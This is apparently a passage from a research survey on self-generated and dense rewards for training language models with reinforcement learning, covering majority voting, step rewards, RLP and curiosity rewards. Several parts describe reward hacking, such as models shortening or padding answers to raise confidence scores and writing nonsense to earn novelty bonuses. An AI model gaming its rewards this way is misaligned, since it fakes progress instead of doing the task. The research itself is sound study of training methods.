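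new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over four updates. The penalty doesn't stop this, because it measures distance from the previous policy, which changes with each update.

Although real updates make only part of this change, He et al. conclude that p still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. The updates must also not shrink too fast, because otherwise p could keep rising but level off below 1.

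The formula does not use the correct answer. If 40% of the model's answers are 12 and 30% are 15, training pushes the share of 12s toward 100%. Accuracy on that problem rises from 40% toward 100% if 12 is correct, but falls from 30% toward zero if 15 is correct.

### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained with a majority-voting reward at first matched or outscored a copy trained on correct answers. Its scores then fell, although the majority-voting reward kept rising.

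They tuned four settings for five such rewards, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

Each reward's formula affected how it failed. One confidence reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. At 0.9 per token, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two rewards that average confidence over the tokens led to answers that were too long, because the model could raise the average by repeating predictable text. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was based on majority voting.

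The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward, to see whether training corrected mistakes. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

Training on wrong answers did not always hurt performance on other problems. In another test, the model trained on one of six problems for which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong, yet it learned to solve two other problems. The model's most confident answers to those two were usually correct, so a general increase in confidence helped.

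The size of the training set also affected stability. The model remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much in general. These rewards may therefore be useful for adapting a model to a small set of problems, but not for long training on a large one.

They also tested a reward based on self-checking in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and judged whether it was correct, which is much easier than finding a correct one. The judgments got less accurate around step 200 but recovered, and the model kept improving. An instruction-tuned version's accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. This is only one puzzle, but it suggests that a model can learn from its own judgments if checking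 an answer is easier than producing it.

### Rewarding each step of an answer

A dense reward could identify which parts of the model's reasoning were useful. DeepSeek tried this and decided against it. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Scoring the steps with a trained network leads to reward hacking, and retraining that network takes more computation.

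DeepSeek gives no scores for these attempts and says they don't prove that step rewards cannot work. It also avoided using neural networks to score final answers on reasoning tasks, so its objection to learned rewards applies to rewards for final answers as well as for individual steps.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar difficulties. The researchers divided answers into steps by sentence, line break or explicit tags, and scored the steps with another model, fixed rules or a measure of uncertainty. None of these rewards helped any of the three model sizes on either dataset.

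Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a method that doesn't require anyone to define or label a step. It cuts each answer at five fixed positions and has the model finish it several times from each cut. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success at that point. The text between two cuts earns the change in this estimate, the same principle RUDDER uses. For example, if one of four endings is correct at one cut and three of four at the next, the text in between earns 0.5 points.

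With four extra endings per cut, the endings made up 91% of all the tokens the model generated. For the same number of tokens, training on the final answer alone allowed 584 updates, while the step reward allowed 50. The table shows how many percentage points more or less accurate a model with 1.5 billion parameters was with each step reward than with the final-answer reward.

| Step reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
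|---|---|---|
| Four endings per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two endings per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One ending per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic that rewards changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic that subtracts predicted success from the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

After an equal number of updates, the reward with four endings was 1.5 points ahead, so a comparison based only on updates would have favored it.

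The critics come closer to isolating the effect of more detailed credit, because they predict success from the model's internal state without generating extra endings. Using them hardly changed accuracy. Better predictions might have helped more, but the lack of feedback during an answer does not seem to have been a serious obstacle in this experiment.

In a separate test that counted only updates, giving the step reward too much weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with the final-answer reward. As with the intrinsic bonuses in Atari games, a reward that encourages useful behavior can still hurt performance if it is too large.

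Singh and colleagues also tried selecting questions with a predicted success rate near one half, similar to how ULEE chooses its goals. Training on these questions raised accuracy by 1.7 points in one model and 0.8 in another, for the same number of tokens. But doubling the initial learning rate helped about as much, so question selection may mainly speed up early learning.

### Results in favour of step rewards

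The largest recent gain comes from *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, in which Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on school maths problems. They compared its intermediate calculations with those in reference solutions. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct steps only | 63.7% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% |
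| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% |

The step reward was 10 points better, but this result doesn't show that giving rewards earlier is better. The step reward is the share of steps that match the reference solution, a single number for the whole answer. The experiment therefore changes what is rewarded while keeping the timing the same.

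A step score contains more information than a right-or-wrong mark on the final answer. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all five answers in a group will be wrong about 77% of the time. A final-answer reward then gives the model nothing to learn from, while a step score can still distinguish a good attempt from a poor one. The step score requires worked solutions, which an intrinsic reward could not use.

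The extra accuracy also came with less coherent reasoning. In a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the answers from the model trained on steps were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. The 90/10 mixture reached 60% and lost less than 3 points of accuracy. Palandye and colleagues report one accuracy score per reward and no measure of variation between runs.

Two other results suggest that step rewards can help in some settings. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that rewarding only final answers made a model worse than before reinforcement learning on abductive tasks, which involve inferring an explanation. Giving the reasoning steps a 20% weight in the reward restored its performance. Singh and colleagues note that VinePPO, which samples endings from every reasoning step, had matched standard PPO's best accuracy in as little as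 a third of the time. However, VinePPO used models already fine-tuned on the task and a different training recipe, and Singh and colleagues' own adaptation of it did not beat GRPO.

Researchers have also applied potential-based shaping to language models. The search agent in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) earns rewards for useful facts it finds during a search. The method groups similar facts and estimates each group's value from the final outcomes. Each group counts only once, so the agent cannot earn more by rewording the same fact.

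### Rewarding useful thoughts during pretraining

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, moved reinforcement learning into pretraining itself. Their method, Reinforcement Learning Pre-training, stops at a point in ordinary text and has the model write a "thought", a passage of reasoning, before it predicts the next token. The reward is

r = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far),

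where p is the current model and p̄ is a slowly updated copy that predicts without a thought. If the copy gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises this to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. If the thought lowers it to 0.1, the reward is −0.69.

After each update, the copy keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say this delay makes reward hacking less likely, but by their formulas the copy has no effect on what the model learns. The model writes several thoughts for the same token, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward. The copy's prediction is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels. Comparing against the copy can show whether thinking helps at all, but the updates depend only on which thoughts help more than others.

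This reward resembles Schmidhuber's early idea of rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. It also avoids the main weakness of majority voting, because the model cannot change the next token in the text by becoming more confident.

This experiment is the closest of these to the two-phase procedure because the models then went through the same further training, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The table gives average scores on maths and science tests.

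| Model and pretraining | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| The same, with more ordinary text prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| The same, with RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| An earlier checkpoint, with RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

RLP's lead over ordinary text prediction shrinks after later training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. It falls from 5.2 points to 2.6 for the smaller model and from 18.5 points to 2.8 for the larger one. Models trained without RLP therefore seem to learn much of the same thing later, though some benefit from RLP remains.

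Writing thoughts also takes far more computation than predicting text directly. With the same computation, ordinary prediction could cover 6 billion tokens of text and RLP only 170 million, but RLP still scored higher (43.4 against 38.0). The models were compared before the further training, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead would have survived it.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues call their reward dense because the model could earn it at every token of a text. But each thought can run to about 2,000 tokens and gets a single reward at the end. The experiments also rewarded only one randomly chosen position per document. Increasing the limit on thought length from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the average score from 11.5 to 42.2, even though the reward then came later.

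The same issue affects their comparison with an earlier method, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which rewards the model only when it predicts the next token correctly. With equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9 and the earlier method 35.7. RLP gives partial credit for a better prediction, but both methods give the reward after the thought. The earlier method also selects difficult tokens in advance. The result favours graded rewards over all-or-nothing ones but provides little evidence about timing.

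### Curiosity in language-model agents

A language model can also act as an agent that uses tools or moves through a simulated world. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that many "curiosity" rewards for these agents measure the wrong thing. Some give a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability, which encourages varied writing but doesn't test any prediction about the environment. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise such a score by writing nonsense, a new version of the noisy-television problem in which the model produces the noise itself.

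Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, look at the environment's response instead. Their agents often repeated invalid actions or moved back and forth between the same places. The intrinsic reward is therefore a penalty:

- −γ if the new observation has already appeared in the episode
- 0 if it has not

Here γ is the size of the penalty, not the discount factor. Since the reward is never positive, an agent can't accumulate positive reward by repeating a loop like the one with the light switch. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, invalid actions tend to produce the same error message, so the penalty also discourages an agent from trying a series of invalid actions. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer repeated or invalid actions in ALFWorld and in an online shopping task.

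In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a coverage reward. They list the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should find in each environment, then reward the agent for the share it discovers. Training alternates between exploring without a task and completing tasks for the task reward. Agents with exploration training explored more widely and did better on later tasks than agents trained only on tasks, which explored a narrow part of each environment. The reward is not fully intrinsic, because the checklist uses information about the environment that the agent doesn't have.

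Before a task, their agent can explore for a fixed number of steps and then write a summary of what it found. The summary carries this knowledge over to the task without any change to the agent's weights. But an agent may not use the information it finds. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) reports experiments in which agents could come across complete solutions to their tasks. On one set of computer tasks, they discovered the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50%. On another, they saw it in more than 90% of attempts and used it in fewer than 7%.

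### How much depends on the starting model

Small agents in gridworlds usually start with random weights, so an experimenter can attribute most of what they know to the training reward. With language models, the same reward can have very different effects depending on what the model has already learned from text. In DeepSeek's first experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the scores of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters on its main mathematics test. The same approach worked with models of 32 billion parameters and above.

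He et al. measured this dependence by training seven models with majority voting until fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with the correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach this point. Those that took longer also tended to improve more when trained on correct answers.

The type of earlier training mattered as well as model size. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed by step 200. A related model of the same size, already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers, kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout. A ranking of rewards for one language model may therefore not hold for another, even when the task and the learning algorithm are the same.
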